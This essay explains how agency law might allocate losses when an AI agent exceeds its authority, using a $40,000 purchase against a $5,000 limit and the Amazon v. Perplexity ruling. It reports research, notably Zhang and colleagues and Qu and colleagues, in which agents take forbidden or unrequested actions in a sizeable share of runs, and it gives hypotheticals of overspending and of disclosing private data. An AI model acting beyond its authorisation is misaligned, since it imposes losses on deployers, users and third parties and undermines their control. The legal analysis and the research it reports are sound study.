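# Who bears liability when an AI agent exceeds its intended authority

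## How the law divides losses when a human agent oversteps

Agency law sets the rules under which one person's act can legally count as another's. Companies depend on it because they can act only through people. *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs* (Kleinberger, 2011) gives the examples of a manager who accepts a tenant for a building's owner, a broker who sells land while its owner travels, and a teller who takes deposits for a bank. The person who hands over the task is the principal, the person who takes it on is the agent, and the outsider with whom the agent deals is the third party. The relationship exists when both sides agree, by words or conduct, that the agent will act for the principal and under the principal's control. It doesn't require a contract or pay.

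An agent sometimes does more than the principal wanted, for example by paying too much or selling something that was not for sale. The third party expects the deal to stand, but the principal never wanted it, and one of the three has to bear the loss.

An AI agent is software that uses AI to choose and take actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes how companies now offer such software to book and pay for a holiday or to handle a firm's sales. The software can sell a product for half its value, just as a careless salesperson can. Kleinberger denies that a computer program can be an agent in the legal sense. Desai and Riedl would not apply agency law directly to software either, but they use it as a guide to the harms that designers should prevent.

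### The kinds of authority

American courts take much of their vocabulary from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006). A restatement is a summary of judge-made law written by a private body of judges, practitioners and professors. No legislature enacts it, but it influences courts. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* describes a federal appeals court applying this one as the federal common law of agency.

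An agent has **actual authority** when, at the time of acting, the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has said or done towards the agent, that the principal wants the act. This includes express authority to do what the principal spelled out and implied authority to do whatever else is necessary or incidental to the task. In Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025), an agent whose job is to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf, but an assistant given $5 to fetch a coffee probably may not charge a $12,000 espresso machine to the boss's account. In *Koricic v. Beverly Enterprises-Nebraska* (2009), also in the casebook, a mother had let her son sign her nursing home admission papers. The Supreme Court of Nebraska held that he had no authority to sign the accompanying arbitration agreement, because the home did not require it for admission.

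**Apparent authority** is the power to bind a principal through an act that the principal never authorised. It exists when the third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority and can trace that belief to something the principal said or did. The agent's own assurances are not enough. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Apparent Agency*, apparent agency "can never arise solely from the acts of the alleged agent". Singapore Law Watch's *Law of Agency* gives a commercial reason for the doctrine. If only actual authority counted, outsiders would have to make inquiries before dealing with an agent, which would make trade slower and more expensive.

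**Estoppel** covers a principal who gave no such sign but either caused the third party's belief, intentionally or carelessly, or knew of it and took no reasonable steps to correct it. The third party must also have changed position to its detriment because of the belief. **Ratification** is a principal's later acceptance of an unauthorised act, which then takes effect as if the agent had acted with actual authority.

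A principal is **undisclosed** when the third party has no notice that the principal exists, so the agent seems to be acting for itself. Apparent authority cannot arise because the third party has seen nothing that it could trace to a principal. The American Law Institute therefore has a separate rule that an undisclosed principal may not rely on private instructions that limit the agent's authority to less than a third party would reasonably have expected if it had known there was a principal.

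### The order of the questions

A court can decide who bears the loss by asking up to four questions in order, stopping at the first yes.

1. Did the principal authorise the act, expressly or by implication?
2. Did the principal make the act look authorised, or let the third party go on believing that it was?
3. Did the principal accept the act afterwards?
4. If none of this binds the principal, what does the agent owe the third party?

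The Arkansas Court of Appeals went through most of this list in *White v. Thomas* (1991), which Open Casebook's *Agency* reprints. Bradford White sent a part-time assistant, Betty Simpson, to a land auction with a signed blank cheque for the deposit. He told her to bid up to $250,000 for a farm and left for Europe. Simpson bid $327,500 and won 217 acres. When she realised she had exceeded the limit, she agreed to sell about 45 of those acres to Stanley and Mary Thomas, who had bought the farmhouse at the same auction. She signed the agreement under a power of attorney that did not exist. White came home and completed the purchase despite the price. He repudiated the sale to the Thomases as soon as he heard of it, and they sued him for the land.

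The Thomases lost. White had given no express authority to sell, and the court found no implied authority, since selling part of the farm was not necessary to buying it. Although the blank cheque might have suggested some authority to buy, nothing White had done suggested authority to sell, and the Thomases had relied on Simpson's word alone. Estoppel failed because White neither knew nor should have known what Simpson was telling people. White's acceptance of the purchase did not ratify the sale, which was a separate contract with different people. The last question on the list, whether Simpson herself had to pay the couple, remained open because they had not put it to the court.

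The basis for such a claim is the **warranty of authority**, an implied promise to the third party that the agent has the authority it claims. Under section 6.10 of the Restatement, a person who purports to contract for someone else without the power to bind them must compensate the third party for the resulting loss, including the benefit it expected from the principal's performance. This applies even if the agent was not at fault. The agent is not liable if the principal ratifies the contract, if the agent gave notice that it was making no such promise, or if the third party knew that the agent had no actual authority. English judges created the rule in *Collen v Wright* (1857), where they held a land agent liable for signing a farm lease that the owner had not authorised, and did not ask whether the agent had been negligent.

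American courts and legislatures adopted the rule. The Florida District Courts of Appeal (1970) revived a claim on this ground against the Florida Thoroughbred Council, which a document had named as acting for the State Racing Commission. The revived claim did not extend to the other defendants, whom the document did not describe that way. California has had the rule in its Civil Code since 1872. Under section 2342, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 2342*, anyone who assumes to act as an agent warrants to everyone who deals with them in that capacity that they have the authority. Section 3318, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, sets the damages at the amount the third party could have "recovered and collected" from the principal, plus the reasonable legal expenses of trying in good faith to hold the principal to the deal. An agent who wrongly claims to act for a bankrupt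 company therefore owes little, because the third party could have collected little from that company even under a valid contract.

An agent who oversteps can also be liable to the principal. Section 8.09 of the Restatement obliges an agent to act only within its actual authority and to follow the principal's lawful instructions. This duty matters most when apparent authority or estoppel has bound the principal to a deal it did not want, because the principal can pay the third party and then recover its loss from the agent. In a case about a salesman who had extended credit, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit stated the general rule that an agent must obey instructions and is liable for failures that cause damage. The court repeated the rule in a later decision available on Justia. Good faith does not excuse the agent here either. DeMott, the Reporter (lead drafter) of the 2006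 Restatement, writes in *Ratification* that many agents who exceed their authority "are simply mistaken" but still breach their duty to the principal.

### A $40,000 order from a clerk with a $5,000 limit

Suppose a company allows its purchasing clerk to place orders of up to $5,000, but the clerk orders goods for $40,000 in the company's name. The company refuses to take them, and by then the seller can resell them for only $28,000. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that nearly every US state has adopted for the sale of goods, has a formula for the seller's loss. New York's version, *Seller's Resale Including Contract for Resale* (New York State Senate, 2014), allows a seller who resells in good faith and in a commercially reasonable way to claim the contract price minus the resale price, plus incidental costs and minus any expenses saved. Ignoring incidental costs and saved expenses,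 the loss is $40,000 minus $28,000, or $12,000.

**If the company authorised the order**, it bears the $12,000. Actual authority depends on what the clerk could reasonably understand the company to want, so the order could be authorised despite the clerk's limit. If a manager had written to the clerk the day before, "Get everything we need for the spring, whatever it costs", a court might well find that the message had lifted the limit. The company would then have no claim against the clerk, who did what the company appeared to want.

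**If the company made the order look authorised**, it still has to pay the seller. Suppose the same clerk had placed three earlier orders of about $40,000 with this seller, and the company had paid every invoice. A manager had approved each order internally, but the seller knows nothing of the approvals or the limit. A principal can also create apparent authority by placing an agent in a position where such acts look reasonable to outsiders, as the Supreme Court of Indiana accepted in *Gallant Insurance Co. v. Isaac* (2001), which Open Casebook also reprints. Estoppel could also require the company to pay, for example if it received the seller's confirmation of the order and ignored it while the seller turned another customer away.

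In either case the company owes the seller $12,000, but this time the clerk has disobeyed an instruction and owes the company the same sum. The clerk therefore ultimately bears the loss, if the clerk can pay.

*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent who has $100 to send a document by overnight mail and spends $150. The agent has to pay the $50 difference. By the same subtraction, the clerk would owe the company $35,000, which is far more than the company has lost. If the company takes the goods, it has something worth $28,000, and if it refuses them, it pays the seller $12,000. The overspend is a fair measure of the loss on a courier's fee, where the extra money buys nothing the principal can resell, but it overstates the loss on goods with a market price.

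**If the company accepts the order afterwards**, it owes the full price. *Another Trip Around Article 2 Remedies* (2022) notes that a seller recovers the unpaid contract price from a buyer who accepts the goods and then breaches. The company pays $40,000 for goods worth $28,000 and bears the $12,000 loss. According to DeMott, ratification normally also ends the principal's claims against the agent, but US law makes an exception for a principal who ratifies only to avoid a loss. In the Restatement's example, an agent lends out the principal's money without authority and the borrower becomes insolvent. The principal then files a claim in the bankruptcy to recover what it can. This ratifies the loan but does not release the agent. A company that kept the clerk's goods only because refusing them would have cost it more could argue that the same exception applies.

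A company that is free to choose would rarely ratify at these prices. DeMott compares the power to ratify to an option, because the principal can see how the market has moved before deciding. If the goods had risen to $45,000, the company would have accepted them and kept the $5,000 gain. US law partly protects the seller by letting it withdraw at any time before the company ratifies, but English law does not.

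**If the company did not authorise the order, make it look authorised or accept it**, it owes nothing, and the seller's claim is against the clerk. Under the warranty of authority, the clerk owes the $12,000 that the seller would have collected from the company. In California, the clerk also owes the reasonable cost of a good-faith attempt to enforce the order against the company. If the company could have paid only half of the claim, the Californian measure falls to $6,000 plus those costs. A seller who knew that the clerk had no authority for the order cannot claim under the warranty and bears the loss. In practice, the seller also bears the loss if the clerk has no money, which is why Singapore Law Watch warns that the agent's liability may be "cold comfort" to the third party.

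### The same order from an AI agent

Suppose the company instead gives the same $5,000 limit to an AI agent, which places the same $40,000 order. The company is the deployer, the person or organisation for whom an AI agent works. The software has no legal personality and no assets, so neither the seller nor the company can sue it. Assuming courts apply the remaining rules as they would to a human clerk, the $12,000 loss falls as follows.

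| What the court finds | Human clerk who can pay | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| The company authorised the order | Company | Company |
| The company made the order look authorised | Clerk, after the company has paid the seller | Company |
| The company accepted the order afterwards | Company, or the clerk if the company accepted only to avoid a loss | Company |
| None of these | Clerk | Seller |

Wherever the middle column lists the clerk, the company or the seller bears the loss instead when the agent is software. The dispute over apparent authority therefore matters more. A seller who cannot prove apparent authority against a human clerk's employer can still sue the clerk for the same $12,000. With software, the seller recovers either the full amount from the company or nothing. The company also has no clerk to ask for repayment. It might still have a claim against the developer, the business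 that builds or supplies the AI agent, but not one based on the agent's duty under section 8.09.

Replacing a clerk with software removes a person who could be sued, but many employees could not pay $12,000 anyway, let alone the price of a larger mistake. The threat of liability also encourages restraint before anything goes wrong. Riedl and Desai observe that a principal can never write down every limit, and that human agents fill the gaps knowing that they may have to pay for acts beyond their authority. Software faces no such penalty. In a later article, Desai and Riedl reply that engineering can supply the restraint, arguably better than the law does for people, because an AI agent has to act through software interfaces that control what it can do. An ordering system could, for instance, reject any purchase above $5,000 before it reached a seller. If nobody has built such a check, or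 if it fails, the company and the seller are the only parties to the order who can pay for the mistake.

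## Whether an AI agent is a legal agent or a tool

A company that refuses to pay for a $40,000 order because its AI agent had a $5,000 limit is using an argument from agency law. It treats the software as an agent that exceeded its authority. The seller can reply that the software was only a tool, and that the company placed the order itself, just as it might have through a web form. The choice between these descriptions can decide who bears the $12,000 loss.

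If the AI agent is a tool, its acts are the acts of the company using it. A limit on the agent's authority is then a setting that failed, and the company has no defence merely because the agent exceeded it. The company would need a general contract-law defence, such as mistake. Statutes on electronic contracts often start from the same position but have their own exceptions.

If courts treat the AI agent like a human agent, the limit on its authority can protect the company. The seller then has to prove that the company authorised the order, made it look authorised or accepted it afterwards. A seller that has never dealt with the company and has seen nothing from it except the order may well fail and bear the loss, because an agent's own assurances cannot create apparent authority. The company would have to pay if courts instead treated the AI agent as a tool.

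Whether the AI is a legal agent or a tool matters less for some sellers. If the company had paid a seller's earlier $40,000 invoices, that seller could probably hold it to the new order either way. A seller who knew about the limit would probably lose either way, because that knowledge defeats apparent authority and contract law seldom lets one side exploit a mistake it knows the other has made.

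### Personhood and consent

The orthodox view in US law is that software is a tool. The American Law Institute defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both consent to it. An AI agent is not a person and cannot consent.

The first requirement, being a person, is a matter of legal status, so companies meet it. A company can own property and make contracts in its own name, but an AI agent cannot. The agent must also consent, because agency is a fiduciary relationship in which the agent must put the principal's interests ahead of its own and can be liable for failing to do so. Software owes no such duty, even if a developer programs it to act as though it did.

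The Restatement also addresses software directly. Under a comment on section 1.04, which defines "person" among other terms, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent. According to beSpacific's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, the comment treats programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them. It also says that a malfunction has the same legal consequences for the user as the malfunction of any other instrument, even if neither the user nor the designer anticipated it. This weakens the position of a deployer whose AI agent ignores a spending limit, since the failure looks like a malfunction and not having anticipated it is no excuse. But the comment dates from 2006 and describes programs as they were "at present", which leaves room for a different view of later software.

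Some of the confusion comes from the word "agent". Desai (2026) notes that computer scientists speak of "software agents", but such software need not owe anyone a duty or have agreed to anything.

Anthony Bellia and Shawn Bayern are among the legal scholars who oppose using agency law for software. Automated contracts can still be enforced without it. In 2001, Bellia argued that the best support for enforcing them comes from theories of contract that protect people's ability to pursue reasonable goals through reliable arrangements. On that approach, a company that uses software to trade has created an arrangement others may rely on, and a court need not ask what authority the software had.

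A practical argument also supports the tool view. The deployer picks the software, sets its limits and can test whether they work, while the seller usually sees only the order. If a private limit were a defence, the deployer could accept the orders that turned out well and reject the rest by producing an instruction that nobody outside the company had seen. Principals who use human agents have some of the same freedom, but the seller can at least sue the agent.

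### Agency rules for something that is not a person

One can argue for using agency law without claiming that software is a person. Kerr (1999), in *Spirits in a Material World*, warned that treating an electronic device as an independent legal person could free its human user from liability, because the device would then be the person who made the offer. He proposed keeping the agency rules but dropping the requirement that the agent consent.

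His argument starts from the fact that agency law has separate rules for what the agent and the principal owe each other and for whether the principal is bound to the third party. The duties between principal and agent require consent, but Kerr argues that disputes in electronic commerce concern only the principal and the third party. It is therefore enough that the person who set the device to work gave it authority in some way, even if the device did not consent to this or know about it.

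Samir Chopra and Laurence White also favour treating sufficiently sophisticated programs as legal agents. The status would mainly protect the people who use and deal with such programs, rather than grant the programs rights. It would also let courts draw on a large body of settled law instead of inventing rules for each new kind of software.

Scholz (2017), in *Algorithmic Contracts*, would call an algorithm a "constructive agent" only if its role in forming contracts is like that of a human agent. "Constructive" means that courts would treat the algorithm as an agent even though it is not one. The company using it would count as having authorised or ratified the contracts the algorithm made.

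Scholz focuses mainly on "black box" algorithms, whose decisions even their users cannot fully explain. A contract is supposed to reflect the parties' intentions, and it is hard to say that a company intended a particular deal that it could neither predict nor explain. Agency law can solve this problem because a principal can authorise a class of deals in advance without knowing the terms of each one. Scholz therefore concludes that many black-box contracts are enforceable, and argues that applying agency law makes companies more accountable for their algorithms.

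If a company is bound by an AI agent's contract because it authorised that contract, it can argue that it is not bound when the agent exceeds a clear spending limit. Scholz wants to hold companies to their algorithms' contracts, but without generous rules on apparent authority, this theory could let some of them avoid those contracts.

The comparison with human agents becomes more natural as software makes more decisions. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper on Inyoung Cheong's website, places AI agents between digital platforms, to which users delegate little, and human agents, to whom they delegate fully. If a user asks an AI agent to reschedule the afternoon's meetings around a dentist appointment, the software checks calendars, writes to the other people and proposes new times. Unlike a web form, which transmits what its user typed, it chooses the words and the times. Agency law has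 long dealt with people acting on instructions that leave such choices open.

But greater autonomy does not give software money to pay damages or the ability to consent, and it does not clearly favour the deployer. A dog also makes choices that its owner cannot predict, yet any liability for the harm it causes falls on a person. Arguably, a company that uses unpredictable software to place orders has more reason to bear the cost of a bad order, because it knowingly took the risk.

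### Cheong's objection about loyalty

*Agents Aren't Agents* makes a different objection, that the comparison misleads consumers. People who hear that a product is their "agent" may assume that it must serve their interests as a lawyer or broker must. The paper's first reason to doubt this is that several parties control the software. One company trains the model, another may host it and add its own instructions, and a third may build a product around it with further instructions and tools. The user then adds a request, which developers' instructions can override for safety and security reasons.

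An AI agent therefore cannot give its user the undivided loyalty that agency law expects. The paper does not recommend removing the other controls, since software that obeyed only its user might carry out illegal or harmful commands. The threat of damages would not make the software more loyal, and Kolt (2026) similarly doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on AI agents as they do on people. Users may also find it hard to recover losses from the companies behind the software, whose terms of service can require arbitration, rule out class actions and cap damages.

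The paper also shows that the principal can be hard to identify. In one example, a customer asks Alaska Airlines' AI agent to book a flight for under $300. The customer is at best the third party because the airline deployed the software, even though it seems to be helping the customer. In another, a person uses the coding tool Cursor to update a blog. No agency relationship arises because the tool works under the user's name.

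*Agents Aren't Agents* discusses LitAI, an imaginary literary agency that uses AI agents to pitch new authors to publishers. The author's legal agent is the company. The paper rejects the idea that the software could be LitAI's subagent, an agent whom another agent appoints to help with the work. A subagent must be personally liable to the author and put the author's interests before LitAI's, and the software can do neither. The paper concludes that the only plausible arrangement is for LitAI to be the agent and take full responsibility for what its software does.

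This would again give the others someone to sue. If LitAI's software signed a contract that the author had forbidden, the author could sue LitAI for disobeying instructions. If the contract did not bind the author, the publisher could sue LitAI for breach of warranty of authority. But LitAI offers to represent authors, whereas many companies offer only software. Supplying a shopping assistant does not by itself show that the supplier agreed to act as the shopper's agent, and suppliers can deny it in their terms.

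Cheong's objection is strong against anyone who expects AI agents to owe their users loyalty, but weaker against Kerr, who uses only the rules between the principal and the third party. A court could let a shopper rely on a spending limit against a seller without finding that the shopping software owed the shopper any duty.

### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit had to classify an AI agent in *Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI* (2026). Reuters called the decision the first federal appellate ruling on whether AI agents acting for users may legally access online platforms, according to PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Narrows CFAA Reach in Perplexity Agentic Commerce Ruling*. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an optional AI agent called the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon through the user's own account.

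The court paid close attention to which computers communicate with each other. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, traces its account largely to a brief from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and others. The process has four steps:

1. The user asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon.com.
2. The browser, which runs on the user's computer, requests a page from Amazon's servers and displays it.
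3. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
4. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for navigating the site, and the Assistant carries them out in the browser.

Perplexity's servers therefore guide the shopping without contacting Amazon's servers directly.

Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. According to Ropes & Gray (2026), Perplexity declined to add identifying text that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter also failed to keep the Assistant out. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. A company suing under the CFAA must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation,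 or exceeded its authorised access, and obtained information by doing so. It must also show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in Northern California granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. It barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data it had collected there. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Search Engine Journal. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reads the ruling as extending *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), under which a platform can withdraw an outside company's access even if the platform's users consent. The injunction never took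 effect, because the Ninth Circuit suspended it during the appeal.

On 4 August 2026 a unanimous three-judge panel set the injunction aside. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and "whoever" covers people and organisations. According to the panel, the Assistant could not be the one accessing Amazon because "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Perplexity is a person in this sense, but the judges found that it had not accessed Amazon's computers either. The Supreme Court had already interpreted access as entering a computer system or part of one, and the judges found that Perplexity did not do this by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions. They concluded that the user accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

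Amazon had argued that the Assistant was not a passive browser feature, because Perplexity's servers directed it and Perplexity itself had compared it to an efficient human shopper. Perplexity preferred to compare it to browsers that fill in a customer's address and payment details. The panel did not choose between these descriptions. It distinguished *Power Ventures* because the defendant's own systems in that case had caused messages to be sent directly on Facebook.

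The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguities in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The CFAA carries criminal penalties as well as civil liability, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the court's concern that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminals. The claim under Californian law failed for the same reason as the federal one. The Californian law defines access more broadly, but it too applies to the person who accesses a computer or causes the access.

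Amazon also argued that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price for a shopper. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the panel found this evidence of harm comparatively weak and abstract. Amazon made the argument to show that it needed an injunction, so the court did not have to decide who would pay for a bad purchase.

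The holding covers only access under the CFAA, as applied to the Assistant's dealings with Amazon on the evidence so far. The panel wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," and declined to decide whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims (claims for wrongs such as negligence). ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the judges left open whether a developer with more control over its AI agent could itself be accessing a website. More direct contact between the developer's servers and the website might also change the result. In either case, responsibility would move from the user to the developer, and the software would still not be a legal actor.

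A footnote preserved Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service. Such terms can be legally significant, as an earlier dispute between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ shows. According to Ropes & Gray, hiQ won in the Ninth Circuit on the CFAA, but a lower court later found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent injunction.

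Amazon asked the panel to rehear the case, warning of the "rogue actions and unintended consequences" of AI agents and arguing that website owners were best placed to guard against them (MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the case continued in the district court. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

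By then, Amazon was also blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that its continued access violated the conditions they had accepted as customers. This argument could create legal trouble for users as well as developers. Eric Goldman, whose blog published McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users, since the court has identified them as the ones accessing the site.

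### Why the ruling does not decide who pays for an unwanted purchase

"Authorised" has a different meaning in a hacking case. Under the CFAA, it depends on whether the owner of the computer allowed the access. Amazon's customers had given the Assistant permission, but Amazon had not. When an AI agent overspends, the seller is usually willing to take the order and the deployer objects.

A person can also access a website without agreeing to buy anything. Suppose a shopper asks the Assistant for one ink cartridge and it orders ten. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the shopper accessed Amazon.com. Whether the shopper has to pay for all ten cartridges depends on contract law, and perhaps on the rules on authority. Contract law gives weight to how the order reasonably appeared to the seller. The rule of lenity, which helped Perplexity, helps neither side in an ordinary dispute over a purchase.

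A seller could still use the decision to argue that if the user is the one who enters the store through the Assistant, the user is also the one who presses the button to buy. The shopper could answer that the panel called the Assistant a tool only "for statutory purposes" and acknowledged having "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents. The case also wasn't about a shopper trying to get out of a purchase.

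For now, a US deployer would be unwise to rely on a private spending limit as a defence. The Restatement treats software as an instrument of its user, and the Ninth Circuit's reasoning on access supports this view. Kerr and Scholz give courts a way to apply the rules on authority anyway, but a deployer who wants the protection of those rules will first have to persuade a court to depart from the orthodox view.

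## What an AI agent is authorised to do, and when it exceeds that

A court that applies the rules on authority to an AI agent must first determine what the deployer authorised it to do. This can matter even if the court treats the software as a tool, because a deployer trying to recover money from a supplier will usually need to show that the software departed from its instructions.

### Where the authority comes from

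An AI agent's actual authority comes from fewer sources than a human clerk's, and most of them are in writing. A clerk's authority comes from a job title, a handbook, emails and whatever managers have tolerated before.

| Source | Example | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | "Order the spring stock" | The task, but often little about its limits |
| System prompt, the standing instructions that the software receives before any request | "Ask a manager before using a new supplier" | General rules, which may come from the deployer, the developer or both |
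| Company policy | A purchasing manual | Further limits, if the software has access to it |
| Spending limit | $5,000 per order | The most the agent may spend, but not what it may buy |
| Technical permissions | A password for the ordering system | What the software can do |

In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Brinsa (2026) imagines a user who asks an AI agent to resolve a customer's complaint and expects a draft reply. The deployer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the developer has set it to send messages without confirmation. If a reply discloses private information, no single instruction accounts for the disclosure, and the user, deployer and developer may all have contributed to it.

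An agent must follow the lawful instructions of the principal and of anyone the principal designates. An intern therefore can't raise the company's $5,000 limit by typing a higher number, unless the company lets interns set limits. The developer's default settings are harder to classify. The developer is not the principal, but a company that uses a product knowing it sends emails without asking has arguably agreed to that.

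A policy probably doesn't limit an AI agent's authority if the deployer never gave the agent that policy. A new employee might be expected to ask for the purchasing manual, but an AI agent may have no way to open it.

A principal can also give new instructions during a task, and the agent must interpret them as it reasonably understands the principal would wish when it acts (DeMott, 2015, *Defining agency and its scope*). But a withdrawal of authority takes effect only once the agent has notice of it. If a manager cancels a purchase by email and the AI agent places the order before processing the message, a court would have to decide whether an unread email counts as notice to software.

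### What the software can do and what it may do

An AI agent's access to a working password doesn't prove that the deployer consented to everything the password allows, just as a bookkeeper's key to the safe doesn't authorise them to lend out the cash.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built a test of AI agents around this distinction. They developed 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of overstepping. For each task, they specified the user's request, what counted as completing it, and which actions were out of bounds. They deliberately left the forbidden actions technically possible, but made sure the agent could complete the task without them. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs across four AI models.

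Settings can still be evidence of what a user wanted. *AuthorityLens* (2026) describes three for the coding agent Codex: "Ask for approval", "Approve for me" and "Full Access". Someone who chooses full access has probably agreed that the software does not need to ask before each step. It would be hard to justify treating that choice as consent to everything the software can do.

Researchers may define an agent's authority more narrowly than a court would. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) counts as overreach an agent phoning the airport during a trip when the task did not request a call, or reading the user's bank activity to help with the travel budget. Agency law might well allow the phone call as a normal part of looking after a traveller, but it is less clear that it would allow the agent to read the bank records. The 19.2% in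 the tests by Zhang and colleagues is therefore not an estimate of how often a court would find that an AI agent lacked authority.

### Implied authority and incomplete instructions

Section 2.02 of the Restatement, reproduced by Open Casebook, sets out the test for interpreting a principal's instruction. If the agent knows what the principal means, that meaning applies. Otherwise, the instruction means what a reasonable person in the agent's position would take it to mean in context. That context includes the facts of which the agent has notice and the agent's duty to the principal.

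Desai and Riedl give the example of an assistant who receives an urgent document at 3 p.m. and has to get it to an office about 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The boss picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant chooses a courier that costs $150, although others charge $100 and $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority to choose it, given the urgency and the lack of direction. A principal who gives an agent wide discretion must accept reasonable decisions, including ones the principal later regrets. People who give AI agents short, open-ended requests may therefore authorise more than they realise.

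The agent's position and the customs of a trade can also imply authority, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes. A company that gives an AI agent a purchasing manager's work probably authorises the routine orders such a manager would place, even if nobody lists them.

Online purchases usually require the buyer to accept the seller's terms. The American Law Institute reports a decision by the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit about homeowners whose roofers opened packs of shingles with purchase terms printed on them. The court held that accepting those terms, including an arbitration clause, was incidental to the roofers' authority to buy and install the shingles. Open Casebook gives a contrasting example, in which an agent hired to buy rare books has no authority to sign a contract that also sends the buyer's unrelated claims about school bullying to arbitration. By analogy,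 an AI shopping agent could probably accept a shop's ordinary conditions of sale, but not a clause that gives up rights unrelated to the purchase.

Computer scientists call a similar problem incomplete specification. Desai and Riedl explain that a programmer can completely specify the goal of a chess program if the program can only see the board and move the pieces. A self-driving car's goal is harder to specify, because the car might take the fastest route, the shortest one or the one without tolls. Telling it to "drive safely" is also incomplete, because the safest option is to never leave the garage. The value alignment problem is the difference between what people want and the objective they manage to specify.

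Desai and Riedl compare this gap to the one that implied authority fills. The law applies a standard of reasonableness and holds agents liable when they exceed it, while AI developers train models in advance, typically to be helpful, honest and harmless.

That training may not help much with a particular deployer's limits. A $40,000 order for ordinary stock is wrong only because this company set a $5,000 limit, not because the order is dishonest or dangerous. Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped about as often when the forbidden action caused direct harm (17.9%) as when it did not (20.8%). Having the models reason for longer made almost no difference overall.

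Clear instructions can do a great deal to keep an agent within its authority. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents harmless jobs such as tidying a folder. In one set of scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what the user had agreed to. When the researchers removed only that statement, its rate of overstepping rose to 17.1%. A deployer that writes the agent's limits into the prompt may therefore prevent some disputes, and it will have better evidence in the others.

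### Whose understanding counts

Desai and Riedl point to a comment in the Restatement under which an agent has actual authority for an act only if it actually and reasonably believed that the principal had allowed it. If software has no beliefs, a literal reading means that no AI agent ever has actual authority. A court that wants to apply these rules to software has to replace the belief requirement with something else, much as Kerr proposed dropping the consent requirement.

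The deployer's own understanding is a poor guide to what an AI agent is authorised to do, because a human agent has authority to act on a reasonable reading of an instruction, even if the principal meant something else.

An AI agent's records are more useful for showing which instructions and facts it had received than for showing why it acted. Many agents produce written reasoning before they act, and a line such as "the user wants this today at any price" resembles a belief, but that text may not reflect what led to the action.

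The best substitute is probably the judgment of a reasonable human agent. Section 2.02 already uses that standard when an agent doesn't know what the principal meant, and the standard doesn't require the software to have a mind. A court would ask whether a careful person with the same instructions and information would have thought the company wanted the order.

It is less clear what "the same information" includes. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reports Kolt's concern that it is hard to establish what an AI agent knows or ought to know. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) states that AI agents lack effective memory and can work with only a limited amount of text at once.

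Suppose a manager types the $5,000 limit on Monday. By Friday that message has dropped out of the text available to the software, which orders goods for $40,000. A court that asks what an ordinary clerk would have understood would find no authority, because a clerk would have remembered the limit. A court that asks what someone with only Friday's text would have understood might find that the company authorised the order. If the company did nothing else to make the order look authorised, the choice of test could decide whether the seller gets its $12,000. Holding the company to the order seems fairer, because it chose the software and could have put the limit somewhere permanent.

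### Four ways of overstepping

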